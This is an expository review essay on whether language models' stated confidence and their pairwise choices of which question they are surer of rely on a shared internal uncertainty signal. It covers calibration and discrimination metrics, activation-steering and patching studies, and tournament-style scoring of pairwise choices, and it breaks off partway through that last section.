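# Whether stated confidence and pairwise confidence ranking in language models rest on the same internal uncertainty signal

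## Two ways to ask a model how sure it is, and the shared-signal hypothesis

A user can ask a large language model to rate, with a number or a phrase, how likely its answer to a question is to be correct. This rating is the model's verbalised confidence. The user can also show the model two questions and ask which one it is more likely to answer correctly, a task called pairwise confidence comparison. A low rating can prompt a lawyer to check a citation, and a comparison can determine which of two questions should go to a human expert.

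Stated confidence and pairwise ranking both concern the chance that an answer is correct, so a model might use the same internal estimate for both, stating it in one task and comparing it with another in the other task. To test this idea, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models*, trained models on one task and evaluated them on the other. They found little transfer in either direction. How much that result counts against a single estimate depends on how researchers score the two judgements and what they mean by a shared signal.

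### Tokens, activations and repeated samples

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software running the model picks one, usually at random in proportion to those probabilities. The model computes them by passing the text through a stack of layers, each of which produces long lists of numbers called activations. If a model has an estimate of its own reliability (the latent confidence), that estimate must be encoded in the activations, and a further computation, the readout, must turn it into an output such as "0.85" or "Q2". Fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on examples of the desired behaviour, can change the estimate, the readout or both.

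Because the software picks tokens at random, the same question can produce different answers on different runs. Self-consistency measures how much these answers agree. Steyvers and colleagues draw ten answers to each question and take the share that match the most frequent one, so six matching answers out of ten give a score of 0.6. For trivia questions, where one answer can have several wordings, they first use a second model to group answers that mean the same thing.

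Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, call measures of this kind, and those based on the probabilities of the answer tokens, implicit because an observer infers the confidence instead of the model stating it. Studies they review found that confidence taken from token probabilities follows correctness more closely than the confidence models state. The claim that models carry internal uncertainty signals goes back largely to Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), who trained models to predict whether they could answer a question in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. Together these findings suggest that models have a usable signal that their stated confidence conveys badly. They do not establish that such a signal exists, at least when the evidence is self-consistency, because a score of 0.6 is calculated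 across ten runs and may not match anything within a single run.

### Both tasks on the same two questions

One question in TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia, is "In which English county was Henry 1st born?" The accepted answer is Yorkshire. An easier question, invented for comparison, is "What is the capital of Australia?"

In the single-question task of Steyvers and colleagues, the model receives one question followed by a space for the answer and a space for a confidence score between 0 and 1. Suppose it outputs "Kent" and 0.85 for the first question and, in a separate run, "Canberra" and 0.95 for the second. Neither prompt contains the other question.

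In the comparison task, the model receives both questions in one prompt, labelled Q1 and Q2. The prompt then reads: "Is your confidence in answering correctly higher for question Q1 or question Q2?" It also requests an answer to each question. The software restricts the model's choice to Q1 or Q2. A model that is more confident about the Australian capital outputs Q2.

The two formats also differ in when the model answers. In the single-question task, the model writes its answer before the number, so the computation behind "0.85" can draw on the word "Kent". In the comparison, it chooses a question before writing either answer. *Language Models Prefer What They Know* (Shrivastava, Kumar and Liang, 2025) introduced comparisons across questions as a way to estimate a model's confidence, but there the model answers both questions first and sees those answers beside the questions when it chooses.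 A result from one version of the comparison may not hold for the other.

The format of stated confidence also varies. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) uses an integer from 0 to 100, which the model gives in a separate call after its answer. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the model picks one of ten ordered phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each covering a tenth of the probability scale.

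Psychologists have long asked people to compare their confidence in two decisions, a method called confidence forced choice. In an experiment reported in *Confidence in incomplete visual search*, participants looked for a small target in two successive displays and then chose the display about which they felt more confident. The researchers preferred this to ratings partly because it requires no arbitrary mapping from inner confidence to an external scale. A poor mapping can make ratings misleading even when the underlying confidence is sound. For related reasons, Fleming and Lau (2014) warn in *How to measure metacognition* that response biases, such as a tendency to give high ratings, can distort simple correlations between confidence and accuracy.

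### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence can be judged separately on calibration and discrimination. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct, so about 80% of the answers it gives with 0.8 confidence should be right. Discrimination is how well the confidence values separate correct answers from incorrect ones, regardless of the specific numbers used.

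The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps with larger bins counting for more:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

$N$ is the total number of answers, $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$, and $\mathrm{acc}$ and $\mathrm{conf}$ are the accuracy and average confidence within that bin. Steyvers and colleagues use eleven bins spaced 0.1 apart. Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of predictions, so ECE values from the two papers are not directly comparable.

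Six invented answers show the arithmetic. The last column contains a rescaled version of the confidence values, which comes into play further on.

| Answer | Correct? | Stated confidence | Rescaled confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.95 | 2/3 |
| B | yes | 0.95 | 2/3 |
| C | no | 0.95 | 2/3 |
| D | yes | 0.85 | 1/2 |
| E | no | 0.85 | 1/2 |
| F | no | 0.65 | 0 |

Answers A, B and C are in the top occupied bin. Their average confidence is 0.95 and two of the three are correct, so the gap is about 0.283. D and E have an average confidence of 0.85 and an accuracy of 0.5, a gap of 0.35. F is alone in its bin, with a gap of 0.65. Weighting the gaps by 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6 gives an ECE of about 0.37, all of it from overconfidence.

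For discrimination the standard measure is AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence value than a randomly chosen incorrect one:

$$\mathrm{AUC}=\frac{C}{P}$$

$P$ is the number of pairs with one correct and one incorrect answer, and $C$ is the number of those pairs in which the correct answer has the higher confidence. The table has three correct and three incorrect answers, so there are nine pairs. The correct answer has higher confidence in five of them (A over E and F, B over E and F, D over F) and lower confidence in one (D against C). The other three are ties.

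The AUC depends heavily on how ties are counted. The formula that Steyvers and colleagues print gives ties no credit, so the AUC is 5/9, or 0.56. Under the more common convention, a tie earns half a point and the AUC is 6.5/9, or 0.72. A model that attaches 0.9 to everything gets 0.5, the chance value, under the half-point convention, but zero under strict counting. Steyvers and colleagues report AUCs of 0.52 and 0.53 for an untrained model on two datasets where its confidence values bunch together and carry almost no information about correctness. Strict counting would have put these AUCs well below 0.5, so their software presumably gives ties half a point.

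Language models often produce ties. Shrivastava and colleagues cite an earlier finding that GPT-4 gave a confidence of exactly 0.9 on half of the examples across twelve datasets, which means that at least a quarter of randomly drawn pairs were tied. They add a little random noise to every score before computing their main measure, which breaks each tie roughly at random. That measure is also abbreviated AUC, but it averages the model's accuracy as the model abstains on more and more of its least confident answers. Their paper calls the AUC in the formula above AUROC.

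AUC depends only on the order of the confidence values. Rescaling them with a strictly increasing function $f$ preserves every win, loss and tie, because $f(a)>f(b)$ exactly when $a>b$. The last column of the table shows such a rescaling, with each stated number replaced by the share of answers that were correct at that number. The AUC is still 0.72, while the ECE falls from 0.37 to zero.

The opposite can also happen. Half of the six answers are correct, so a model that assigned 0.5 to all of them would have an ECE of zero, even though its confidence would not distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. Shrivastava and colleagues use the same example to explain why they focus on ranking measures. Researchers who study human confidence value the ranking measure for a similar reason. *Measuring metacognitive performance* explains that it is insensitive to whether a person generally prefers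 high or low ratings. However, Steyvers and Peters note that it is "contaminated" by how well the person or model performs the underlying task, so a difference in AUC is easiest to interpret when accuracy has stayed the same.

Rounding is also an increasing function, but not strictly, because it maps different values to the same one. A model that rounded both 0.95 and 0.85 to 0.9 would create new ties and change its AUC. A coarse readout can therefore reduce discrimination as well as calibration, without any loss in the underlying signal.

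A comparison produces no number, so its calibration can't be measured. Steyvers and colleagues instead score it with two measures related to AUC. AUCc is the share of pairs in which the model picks the question with the higher self-consistency. AUCa is the share in which it picks the question it answers correctly, counting only pairs with one correct and one incorrect answer. Suppose that self-consistency is 0.4 for the question about Henry I and 1.0 for the one about Australia (Q2). Picking Q2 then counts as a success for AUCc. It also counts as a success for AUCa, because "Canberra" is right and "Kent" is wrong. If the model had answered "Yorkshire" instead of "Kent", both answers would be correct, so the pair would count toward AUCc but not AUCa.

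### The hypothesis in symbols

Steyvers and colleagues raise the shared-signal hypothesis in their introduction as a possibility to test. They write that a model may compute a latent confidence for each question in the comparison task before it ranks the two. If the model puts similar latent values into words in the single-question task, then improvement on one task should carry over to the other. They conclude, however, that the two tasks rely on distinct routines.

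In symbols, each question $q$ has a latent confidence $u(q)$. The reported number is a function of it,

$$c(q)=g(u(q)),$$

where $g$ never decreases as $u$ rises. The model chooses $q_1$ over $q_2$ when

$$u(q_1)-u(q_2)+\varepsilon>0,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random noise that varies from one comparison to the next. The same $u$ appears in both expressions, and that is the whole content of the hypothesis. The function $g$ belongs to the number alone.

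Suppose that $u$ is 0.4 for the question about Henry I and 2.9 for the one about Australia, on a scale whose units have no meaning of their own. The function $g$ might turn these values into 0.85 and 0.95. If the noise follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve close to the normal one, the chance of choosing $q_1$ is

$$P(q_1)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(u(q_1)-u(q_2))}}.$$

A difference of 2.5 then leads the model to choose the Australian question about 92% of the time. If two questions have latent values of 1.0 and 1.2, a coarse $g$ may turn both into 0.9, but the model would still choose the second in about 55% of comparisons. Because one signal can produce both results, better discrimination in the comparison task does not prove that there is a second signal.

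If we write $s(q)$ for $e^{u(q)}$, the formula becomes $s(q_1)/(s(q_1)+s(q_2))$. This is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to rank players from match results. Shrivastava and colleagues fit it to many comparisons to get one score per question. The fit assumes that a single scale underlies the choices, but not that the model's stated confidence depends on the same scale. *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) averages a model's stated confidence in a subject area, computes scores from its pairwise choices, and treats both as measures of the model's perceived performance. This assumes that the two measures have at least a common target, which is close to what one would need to show to support the shared-signal hypothesis.

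Confidence comparisons have also been studied in people. Mamassian and de Gardelle (2022) built a mathematical model of how people form confidence judgements and applied it to tasks where people must choose which of two decisions they are more confident in. An earlier experimental paper, *Confidence as a Common Currency between Vision and Audition* (de Gardelle, Le Corre and Mamassian, 2016), found that people compare their confidence in a visual decision and an auditory one as precisely as they compare two decisions within one task. This is good evidence for a common confidence scale across the senses, but the experiments tested only comparisons, so they don't show whether people's confidence ratings come from the same scale.

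### Three rival accounts

A model could also compute two separate signals from common evidence. The network might encode that few of its training texts mention the birthplace of Henry I, or that several counties are candidate answers. One computation could turn this evidence into a number and another into a choice, with no intermediate quantity in common. The numbers and choices would still agree much of the time because they depend on the same evidence, so their agreement is only weak evidence for a single $u$ over this account.

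The two judgements may also rest on signals that partly overlap. Familiarity with the topic, competition between candidate answers and the plausibility of the answer just written could each contribute to both judgements with different weights. The order of events in the tasks makes this account attractive, since the model can use the plausibility of "Kent" when it writes a number after its answer, but not when it chooses a question before answering. Steyvers and colleagues cite brain-imaging research in which some regions carry confidence signals specific to one kind of task while others carry a general one, and they suggest that language models may have a similar mixture.

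The most skeptical account is that neither method measures a confidence signal. A model may state 0.9 because it is repeating a pattern from its training; Shrivastava and colleagues cite research that found many phrases such as "I am 100% confident" in a widely used training corpus. When comparing two questions, the model may pick the shorter one or the one about a more famous subject. Such questions do tend to be easier, so these shortcuts can succeed often enough to look like self-knowledge.

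A subtler version, which Kadavath and colleagues raise in a footnote, is that a model that seems to predict its own success may only have learned how hard questions are in general. Such a model would choose Canberra over Henry I's birthplace because the second question is generally harder, whatever the model knows about either. To partly address this, they compared two models of roughly equal ability trained on different text. Each model was somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's, which suggests some self-knowledge, but general difficulty could still explain much of their performance. An estimate of general difficulty also tracks the chance of a correct answer, so by a loose definition it is already a latent confidence, and two tasks that both relied on it would share a signal, though an uninteresting one.

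### Three senses of "shared"

Two judgements share a signal in the weakest sense when they depend on the same information. If stated numbers and pairwise choices both vary with the model's self-consistency, knowing its self-consistency on each question helps predict both. A single latent confidence would produce this pattern, but so would two separate computations from the same evidence, or two judgements that both depend on general difficulty.

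A more specific sense of a shared signal concerns where the network holds the information. The activations at one layer form a list of perhaps thousands of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with as many dimensions. A direction in that space is a fixed set of weights $w$. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the products gives a single number, $w\cdot h(q)$, where $h(q)$ is the list of activations on question $q$. The two tasks share a direction if the same weights recover the model's confidence in both. The pairwise task complicates this because its prompt contains two questions, so the network must hold either two values in different places or their difference in one. Finding a direction also doesn't show that the network uses it, since activations can carry information that has no effect on what the network writes.

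The strongest sense is causal, meaning that one internal quantity produces both judgements. Raising that quantity for the question about Henry I, with everything else held fixed, should increase the stated 0.85 and make the model more likely to choose that question over the Australian one. The two judgements could still use different directions if the network computes one estimate in an early layer, then encodes it along one direction for the number and another for the choice. A search for identical weights in later layers would then miss the connection. Steyvers and colleagues write of "shared or distinct uncertainty representations", which could mean either the directional or the causal sense, but their experiments measure only the models' outputs.

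## How a model produces a confidence number

Researchers can test whether a signal is shared in the causal sense only by changing a network's activations and observing the effect on its output. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), all at Google DeepMind, did this for verbalised confidence. They worked mainly on Gemma 3 27B, a 62-layer Google DeepMind model, and repeated many of the experiments on Qwen 2.5 7B and on Magistral Small 24B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers.

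### Computed on request or stored in advance

A language model keeps a separate list of activations for each token, and every layer updates all of these lists. Attention moves information between tokens, but only from earlier tokens to later ones. So when the model processes "Kent" as the answer to the question about Henry I, the activations at that token cannot depend on a request for a rating that comes later in the text.

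This makes it possible to test when the network computes its confidence. Under the just-in-time hypothesis, the network computes it only when it reaches the request for a rating, by combining information about the question and the answer. Under the cached retrieval hypothesis, the network computes it while processing the answer, whether or not a request follows. It then stores the value in nearby activations and retrieves it when it reaches the request.

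Kumaran and colleagues also ask what the confidence value measures, using a distinction from research on human and animal decisions. In a first-order account, confidence is a direct readout of the evidence that produced the decision, which for a language model is the probabilities it gave to the tokens of its answer. In a second-order account, a separate computation evaluates the decision using partly different information. This lets a second-order system detect an error in an answer it has already given, which a purely first-order system can't do because the evidence that favoured the wrong answer also sets the confidence. This question is separate from when the value is computed, since a network could store a value in advance that merely summarises token probabilities.

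In the main experiments, the prompt shows Gemma a TriviaQA question and the answer that Gemma gave in an earlier run, followed by a line break. More than a hundred tokens of instructions follow, listing ten phrases from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The prompt ends with the word "Confidence" and a colon. Most of the experiments concern two tokens, the newline directly after the answer and the final colon. At the colon, the network produces the first token of the rating, which determines the whole rating because each phrase begins with a different token. Each phrase is scored as the midpoint of its range, which is 0.85 for "Highly likely". Over 7,858 questions, Gemma answered 77.4% correctly, and its ratings had an ECE of 0.12 and an AUC of 0.71.

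In this set-up, Gemma reads its answer instead of writing it. The authors argue that this makes no difference, because activations depend only on the preceding text. That is true when the preceding text is identical, but this prompt, unlike an ordinary conversation, opens by introducing an answer that Gemma gave earlier. The opening doesn't mention a rating, but it may still encourage Gemma to evaluate the answer.

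### Changing the activations at one token

Activation steering adds a vector to the activations at one token and one layer:

$$\tilde h = h + \alpha v$$

Here $h$ is the original list of activations, $v$ is the vector and $\alpha$ sets the strength. To find $v$, Kumaran and colleagues took 25 answers that Gemma had rated "Almost certain" and 25 that it had rated "No chance", averaged the activations in each group, and subtracted the low average from the high one. All 50 answers were correct, so the vector can't simply encode the difference between right and wrong answers. The researchers scaled the vector to 3% of the size of the activations and set $\alpha$ to 2 or 5.

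Adding the steering vector at the newline raised the confidence rating, and subtracting it lowered the rating. Both effects should have been small if the network computed confidence only at the final colon. They were largest at layers 21–25, while steering at the colon worked best at layers 30–35, which fits a value that forms at the newline and reaches the colon later. Steering had no effect at the token immediately after the newline or at the first token of the answer. It did work at the last token of the answer, but the authors set that result aside because the activations there also encode the answer.

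Activation patching copies activations from one run into another. For this experiment the authors chose 200 questions on which Gemma was highly confident. They first hid the answer from the network by replacing the input for each answer token with an average over 100 other questions. Gemma's rating dropped to the lowest phrase. They then repeated the corrupted run but restored the original activations at a single token and layer, and measured how much of the lost confidence came back:

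$$\text{recovery}=\frac{c_{\text{patched}}-c_{\text{corrupt}}}{c_{\text{clean}}-c_{\text{corrupt}}}$$

Restoring the newline at layer 25 brought back 24.3% of the confidence, while restoring the next token brought back none (−1.4%). If a rating had fallen from 0.95 to 0.05, recovering 24.3% of the drop would raise it to about 0.27, still in the "Chances are slight" range. Restoring the final colon in the late layers brought back nearly all of the confidence, but this is less informative because the network computes its output directly from the activations there.

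The newline therefore carries enough information to restore about a quarter of the rating by itself. Kumaran and colleagues did not expect full recovery, because all the other tokens stayed corrupted. They concede that retrieval from the newline may be one of several overlapping mechanisms, and in their conclusion they call it the dominant pathway. The patching result supports the claim that it is one pathway, but doesn't show that it is the dominant one.

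Noising tests whether the network depends on the information at a token. It replaces the activations there with their average over 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence questions, which removes anything specific to the current question. Noising the newline partly disrupted the confidence ratings, most strongly at layer 25. Noising the final colon also disrupted them, and the effect grew after layer 30. Noising the token after the newline had no effect on the ratings.

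The patching and noising results could also arise if the newline held a summary of the answer's content, from which the network worked out its confidence later. A further experiment tested this by inserting the newline activations from one question into the run for another. If the newline held only content, the inserted activations should disrupt the rating in much the same way whether they came from a high-confidence or a low-confidence question. The recipients were 400 high-confidence questions and 400 low-confidence ones, with repeats in the second group because only 221 low-confidence questions were available. Each recipient received activations from a high-confidence question in one condition and from a low-confidence question in the other.

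The ratings moved toward the donor question's confidence by more than swaps between questions of similar confidence could explain, and the effect peaked at layer 26. This result bears most directly on the shared-signal hypothesis, because a latent confidence $u(q)$ is useful for comparing questions only if its values mean the same thing across questions. Here, a value that Gemma computed for one trivia question shifted its rating of an unrelated answer in the expected direction.

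Any of these interventions could push the network into states it never reaches on its own, and its output might then change for reasons unrelated to confidence. Kumaran and colleagues compare the altered activations with the natural variation between questions and report that they stay within it. Their figures don't support this for the stronger steering. Cosine similarity, which is 1 when the activations keep the same direction, fell to between 0.992 and 0.994 at the newline, whereas 90% of the natural values lie between 0.998 and 1. However, steering of the same strength turned the activations about as far at the token after the newline and had no effect on the rating there, which is better evidence that the result is specific to the newline.

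### The route from answer to rating

To trace how the confidence value moves between tokens, one experiment used attention blocking, which stops one token from drawing on another, over a band of twelve layers. The prompt was shortened for this experiment, leaving only a few tokens between the newline and the final colon, and Gemma gave a single digit from 0 to 9 instead of a phrase.

Blocking the final colon from the question and the answer changed about 10% of the digits, about as many as blocking it from the token after the newline, which served as a control. Blocking it from the newline changed about 21%, with the peak at layers 30–36. Blocking the newline from the answer tokens changed about 20%, with the peak at layers 22–28. Information from the answer thus seems to move to the newline in the middle layers and then to the colon several layers later.

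The cut between colon and newline changed only about 11 percentage points more of the outputs than the control did, and nearly four in five digits stayed the same. A coarse scale may hide part of the effect. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) shows that another model, Qwen3-32B, used only seven of the ten digits when rating its answers on a sentiment dataset, and mostly chose 8 or 9. If Gemma behaves similarly, its confidence could weaken without changing the digit it outputs. Consistent with this, the cut also markedly reduced Gemma's preference for its original digit over the others.

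With the full prompt, blocking the colon from drawing on the newline had no effect. The authors suggest that the instructions between the two tokens relay the value, so it can still reach the colon when the direct link is cut. When they blocked every later token from drawing on the newline, 20% of the ratings changed. Blocking every later token from drawing on any part of the answer changed 70%. When they exempted only the newline from this second block, 40% changed. The newline route therefore preserved many ratings, but much information evidently reaches the output in other ways.

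These experiments are evidence against the idea that the model computes confidence at the final colon, directly from the question and answer. They are weaker evidence against the broader idea that it computes confidence on request, because the instruction tokens also come after the answer. The model could evaluate the answer at some of those tokens and pass the result to the colon. The effects of steering and swapping at the newline show that a confidence value exists before the request, but they don't rule out further computation after it.

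The newline played a similar role when Gemma gave numbers from 0 to 100 and when it answered mathematics problems and multiple-choice questions. It also played this role in Qwen 2.5 7B, although steering was less effective in that model. In Magistral, patching and swapping at the newline worked, but noising had no effect. Information about confidence builds up along Magistral's written reasoning and is strongest at its last token, so the network can probably still retrieve it from there when the newline is noised.

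### What the stored value measures

Kumaran and colleagues trained linear probes on 3,000 questions to predict Gemma's rating from its activations. The probes could predict the rating at the newline in earlier layers than at the final colon, as the cached account implies. But they could also predict it at the token after the newline, where steering and patching had no effect, so the causal evidence comes from those interventions rather than the probes.

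Probes do help to decide between the first-order and second-order accounts. The authors summarised the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens in six ways: the mean, the minimum, the maximum, the variance, and the values for the first and last token. They then asked how much better a regression could predict the rating if it had the newline activations as well:

$$R^2_{\text{unique}}=R^2_{\text{both}}-R^2_{\text{tokens}}$$

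The six measures together explained 10% of the variation in the ratings ($R^2 = 0.10$). The newline activations explained a further 38% at layer 40, where their contribution was largest.

The size of that contribution depends on how the authors fitted the probes. In another analysis, which used a different setting for the penalty on large probe weights, newline activations alone explained about 75% of the variation, so the 38% figure is probably an underestimate. A regression on thousands of activations also has an advantage because it can combine information in many more ways than a regression on six summaries, though the authors tested both on questions outside their training data.

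Activations at the token just before the answer begins produce the answer's first token. Steering, patching and noising them all left the rating unchanged, and probes at this token explained only about 20% of the rating's variation. If the rating were a readout of the evidence behind the answer, these interventions should have changed it. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the network evaluates how well the answer fits the question in a computation separate from the one that produced the answer, as a second-order account holds.

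That conclusion rules out a simple readout of token probabilities, but not every first-order account. The six measures describe only one wording of one answer. A model may divide its probability among several wordings with the same meaning, or put nearly all of it on an answer's first token while several continuations remain plausible. Self-consistency, measured with answers grouped by meaning, would capture some of this, but it was not one of the six measures, and the stored value might track it closely.

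A richer evaluation is not necessarily more accurate. The mean log-probability of the answer's tokens separated Gemma's correct answers from its incorrect ones with an AUC of 0.75, slightly better than its ratings did, at 0.71. The additional information in the rating may concern something other than correctness. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* reports that stated confidence is a better predictor of whether a model will later submit its answer or abstain than of whether the answer is right.

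### Why an informative signal can give a poor number

The network has to express whatever it has stored as a token, and models use very few of the numbers available. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to rate their confidence in their answers on a scale from 0 to 100, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 possible numbers. For every model, the three most common numbers made up between 78% and 92% of the ratings, and the most common one was always 90, 95 or 100. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 68% of its answers a rating of 100, but only 79% of those were correct. GPT-5.2 gave 42% of its answers a rating of 95, and 85% of those were correct.

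This is what a coarse function $g$ would produce. The ratings still kept a good deal of information about which answers were more likely to be right, with AUCs between 0.74 and 0.88. If $g$ causes part of the loss, changing the scale should change the quality of the ratings even when the answers stay equally accurate. Dai and Wang tested this with a measure of metacognitive efficiency, which compares how well confidence separates right from wrong answers with how well the model performs the task. A value of 1 means the ratings lose no information. On a scale from 0 to 20, efficiency rose from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.82 to 0.89 for LLaMA-4-Maverick, while accuracy remained stable.

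The measure may partly explain these gains, because it divides ratings into high and low at 0.9 or 0.95, very close to where most of them lie. A small change in the number a model gives most often could then move many ratings across the line. A separate test supports the view that the ratings are partly habitual. When Dai and Wang raised the lowest permitted rating from 0 to 60, the models' ratings still clustered near the top instead of spreading over the new range.

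Small models are worse at stating their confidence. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters gave near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when a brief prompt asked for a percentage. Linear probes on the same questions still separated correct from incorrect answers with AUCs between 0.6 and 0.8, and the paper attributes the gap to a "readout failure". *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) notes that ratings clustered at the top of the scale can't be used to rank individual answers, though a more detailed prompt might elicit better ratings.

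A model may base its stated confidence largely on information other than its internal accuracy signal, rather than just rounding that signal to a coarse scale. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, trained one probe to predict the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 7B and another to predict its stated confidence. The probes reached $R^2$ values of 0.55 and 0.85, respectively, but their directions were almost at right angles, so a change along one would barely affect the other probe's prediction. If stated confidence were just a rounded version of the accuracy signal, the two directions would probably overlap more.

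### Components that inflate the rating

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, searched for the parts of a network that raise stated confidence. They worked mainly on two small models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which answered a question and then rated their confidence in the answer from 0 to 99. For each wrong answer, the researchers reran the rating step with the correct answer in its place. They kept the cases where this sharply reduced confidence and looked for the components responsible for the difference.

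Because the printed number moves in steps, the researchers measured confidence from the logits, the raw scores a network gives each candidate token before choosing one. They took the average logit for a set of high ratings (70 to 99) and subtracted the average for a set of low ones (0 to 30). They then used the gradients of this difference to estimate how much each connection in the network contributed to it. This approximates patching every connection separately, which would take too long with more than half a million of them.

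The components that mattered most act at the final token of the prompt, mainly in the middle and late layers. In Qwen, almost all of them are multilayer perceptrons, the blocks in each layer that transform the activations at each token separately. In Llama, an attention head in layer 14 had the largest effect. About 3,000 connections, fewer than 0.6% of the total, reproduced at least 70% of the inflation. Removing them eliminated 74–79% of the score difference on two sets of factual questions. Eight of the top ten components in Qwen, and seven of the top ten in Llama, were the same in all three datasets.

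Steering ten of these components away from high confidence corrected the ratings. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, Llama's ECE fell from 0.570 to 0.020 and Qwen's from 0.492 to 0.111. The improvements on multiple-choice questions were smaller, at most 57% for Llama and 33% for Qwen.

These are gains in calibration and not necessarily in discrimination. The Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and the outcome (1 for a correct answer, 0 for an incorrect one), gets worse if either calibration or discrimination does. Strengthening the steering of Llama from 0.5 to 0.6 improved the ECE from 0.063 to 0.020 but worsened the Brier score from 0.146 to 0.161. Since calibration improved, the stronger steering probably removed useful differences in confidence between answers. Platt scaling, a simpler method that fits an S-shaped curve to the finished ratings, also corrects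 much of the miscalibration. It reduced Llama's ECE on PopQA to 0.008 without changing the network.

To test whether the components respond to correctness, Zhao and colleagues replaced Qwen's wrong answers with four kinds of substitute. One wrong answer was "architect", which Qwen gave when asked for Henry Feilden's occupation.

| Substitute for the model's answer | Example | Average change in score difference | Top-ten components shared with the main result |
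|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | politician | −8.50 | 10 |
| Same answer in other words | political leader | −8.24 | 9 |
| Plausible wrong answer | priest | −7.71 | 10 |
| Unrelated phrase of similar length | board game | −8.68 | 7 |

Confidence fell by roughly the same amount whether the substitute was right, wrong or absurd. The authors infer that the components produce confidence in whatever answer the model has committed to, regardless of its truth. They contrast this with research suggesting that a network's uncertainty arises largely in the same parts that support factual recall. In their own comparison, only three of the ten components most important for the rating were also among the ten most important for the answer.

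The table also fits another reading. In every case it includes, the model was wrong and rated the correct answer far below its own. A model that has falsely learned that Feilden was an architect should give low confidence to both "politician" and "priest". A genuine estimate of how well each answer fits what the model has learned would therefore produce the same four results. In cases where substituting the correct answer raised confidence, the authors found a different set of components, which included none of the original top ten. So at least in Qwen, the rating can respond to the correct answer, but through other parts of the network.

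The inflation could happen after the model retrieves a stored value. In Gemma, the value reaches the final token in the middle layers, and in the smaller models, the inflating components act at the final token. If so, a fairly informative estimate would reach the final token, and the components there would push most estimates to the top of the scale. Both papers test Qwen 2.5 7B, but neither traces both steps in the same model.

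### Comparing two stored values

Suppose a prompt contains the question about Henry I with the answer "Kent", and then the question about Australia with the answer "Canberra". If the cached account is right, a confidence value is stored at the newline after each answer. At a later token, the model could read both values and compute the difference $u(q_1)-u(q_2)$ without writing either one as a number. The components that inflate ratings act as the model writes a number, so they might not affect this comparison.

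Kumaran and colleagues put only one question in each prompt, so they did not test this. A simple test would be to steer the newline after "Kent" toward high confidence and see whether the model chooses the question about Henry I more often. This would suit Shrivastava and colleagues' version of the task, in which both answers are already in the prompt when the model chooses.

Steyvers and colleagues ask the model to choose between two questions before it has answered either, so there is no newline after an answer from which to retrieve a confidence value. The model would have to rely on what it can estimate from the questions. For trivia, the activations just before Gemma's answer carried little information about its later confidence rating and had no causal influence on it. For multiple-choice questions, however, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* reports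 that activations at the same point explained 39% of the variation in Gemma's stated confidence once the prompt had listed the options, but almost none before it did.

Confidence ratings given before answering can still be useful. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared them with ratings given after answering and found that the later ratings were usually better, but only modestly, with the largest gains in mathematics. A model could therefore compare its confidence on two unanswered questions fairly well. It would have to do so without the values that the cached account places after the answers, because those would not exist yet.

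## How a model chooses the question it is surer of

To choose between the questions about Henry I and Australia by confidence, a model has to estimate its confidence in each, keep each estimate tied to the right label, compare the two, and output the label of the larger one. To state its confidence as a number, it only has to make one estimate and report it. A model could therefore have two accurate estimates and still choose badly, for example by attaching them to the wrong labels.

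The network also processes the two questions differently, because information moves only forward through the text. It processes Q1 without access to Q2, but its activations at Q2 can depend on Q1. It might evaluate Q2 relative to Q1 without ever computing a separate confidence value for Q2. Its choices could still match those of a model that computes $u(q_1)$ and $u(q_2)$ and subtracts one from the other.

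A model could skip all of these steps by picking the shorter question, the one on a more familiar topic, or the one in a particular position in the prompt. Swapping the order of the questions exposes a preference for position, and pairing questions of similar length and topic removes the other two cues. Apparent difficulty is harder to remove, because questions that look hard are usually the ones the model gets wrong. Separating it from confidence requires questions that look easy but that this model gets wrong, or questions that look hard but that it gets right.

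### From choices to scores

Shrivastava and colleagues tested confidence comparisons on five of the strongest models of 2024: GPT-4, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. They used 250 questions from each of 14 multiple-choice datasets, ranging from graduate-level science to law and everyday reasoning. Each model first answered every question and stated its confidence as a number between 0 and 1. The researchers then paired each question with up to 15 random others and asked the model which of the two it was more confident it had answered correctly. With 15 pairings per question, each question appeared in about 30 comparisons on average, because it was also drawn as a match for other questions.

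One comparison shows only which of two questions ranks higher. To score every question, the researchers treated the questions as players in a tournament and rated them with three methods. The simplest to follow is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that question $i$ beats question $j$ is $s_i/(s_i+s_j)$, where $s_i$ and $s_j$ are the two questions' scores.

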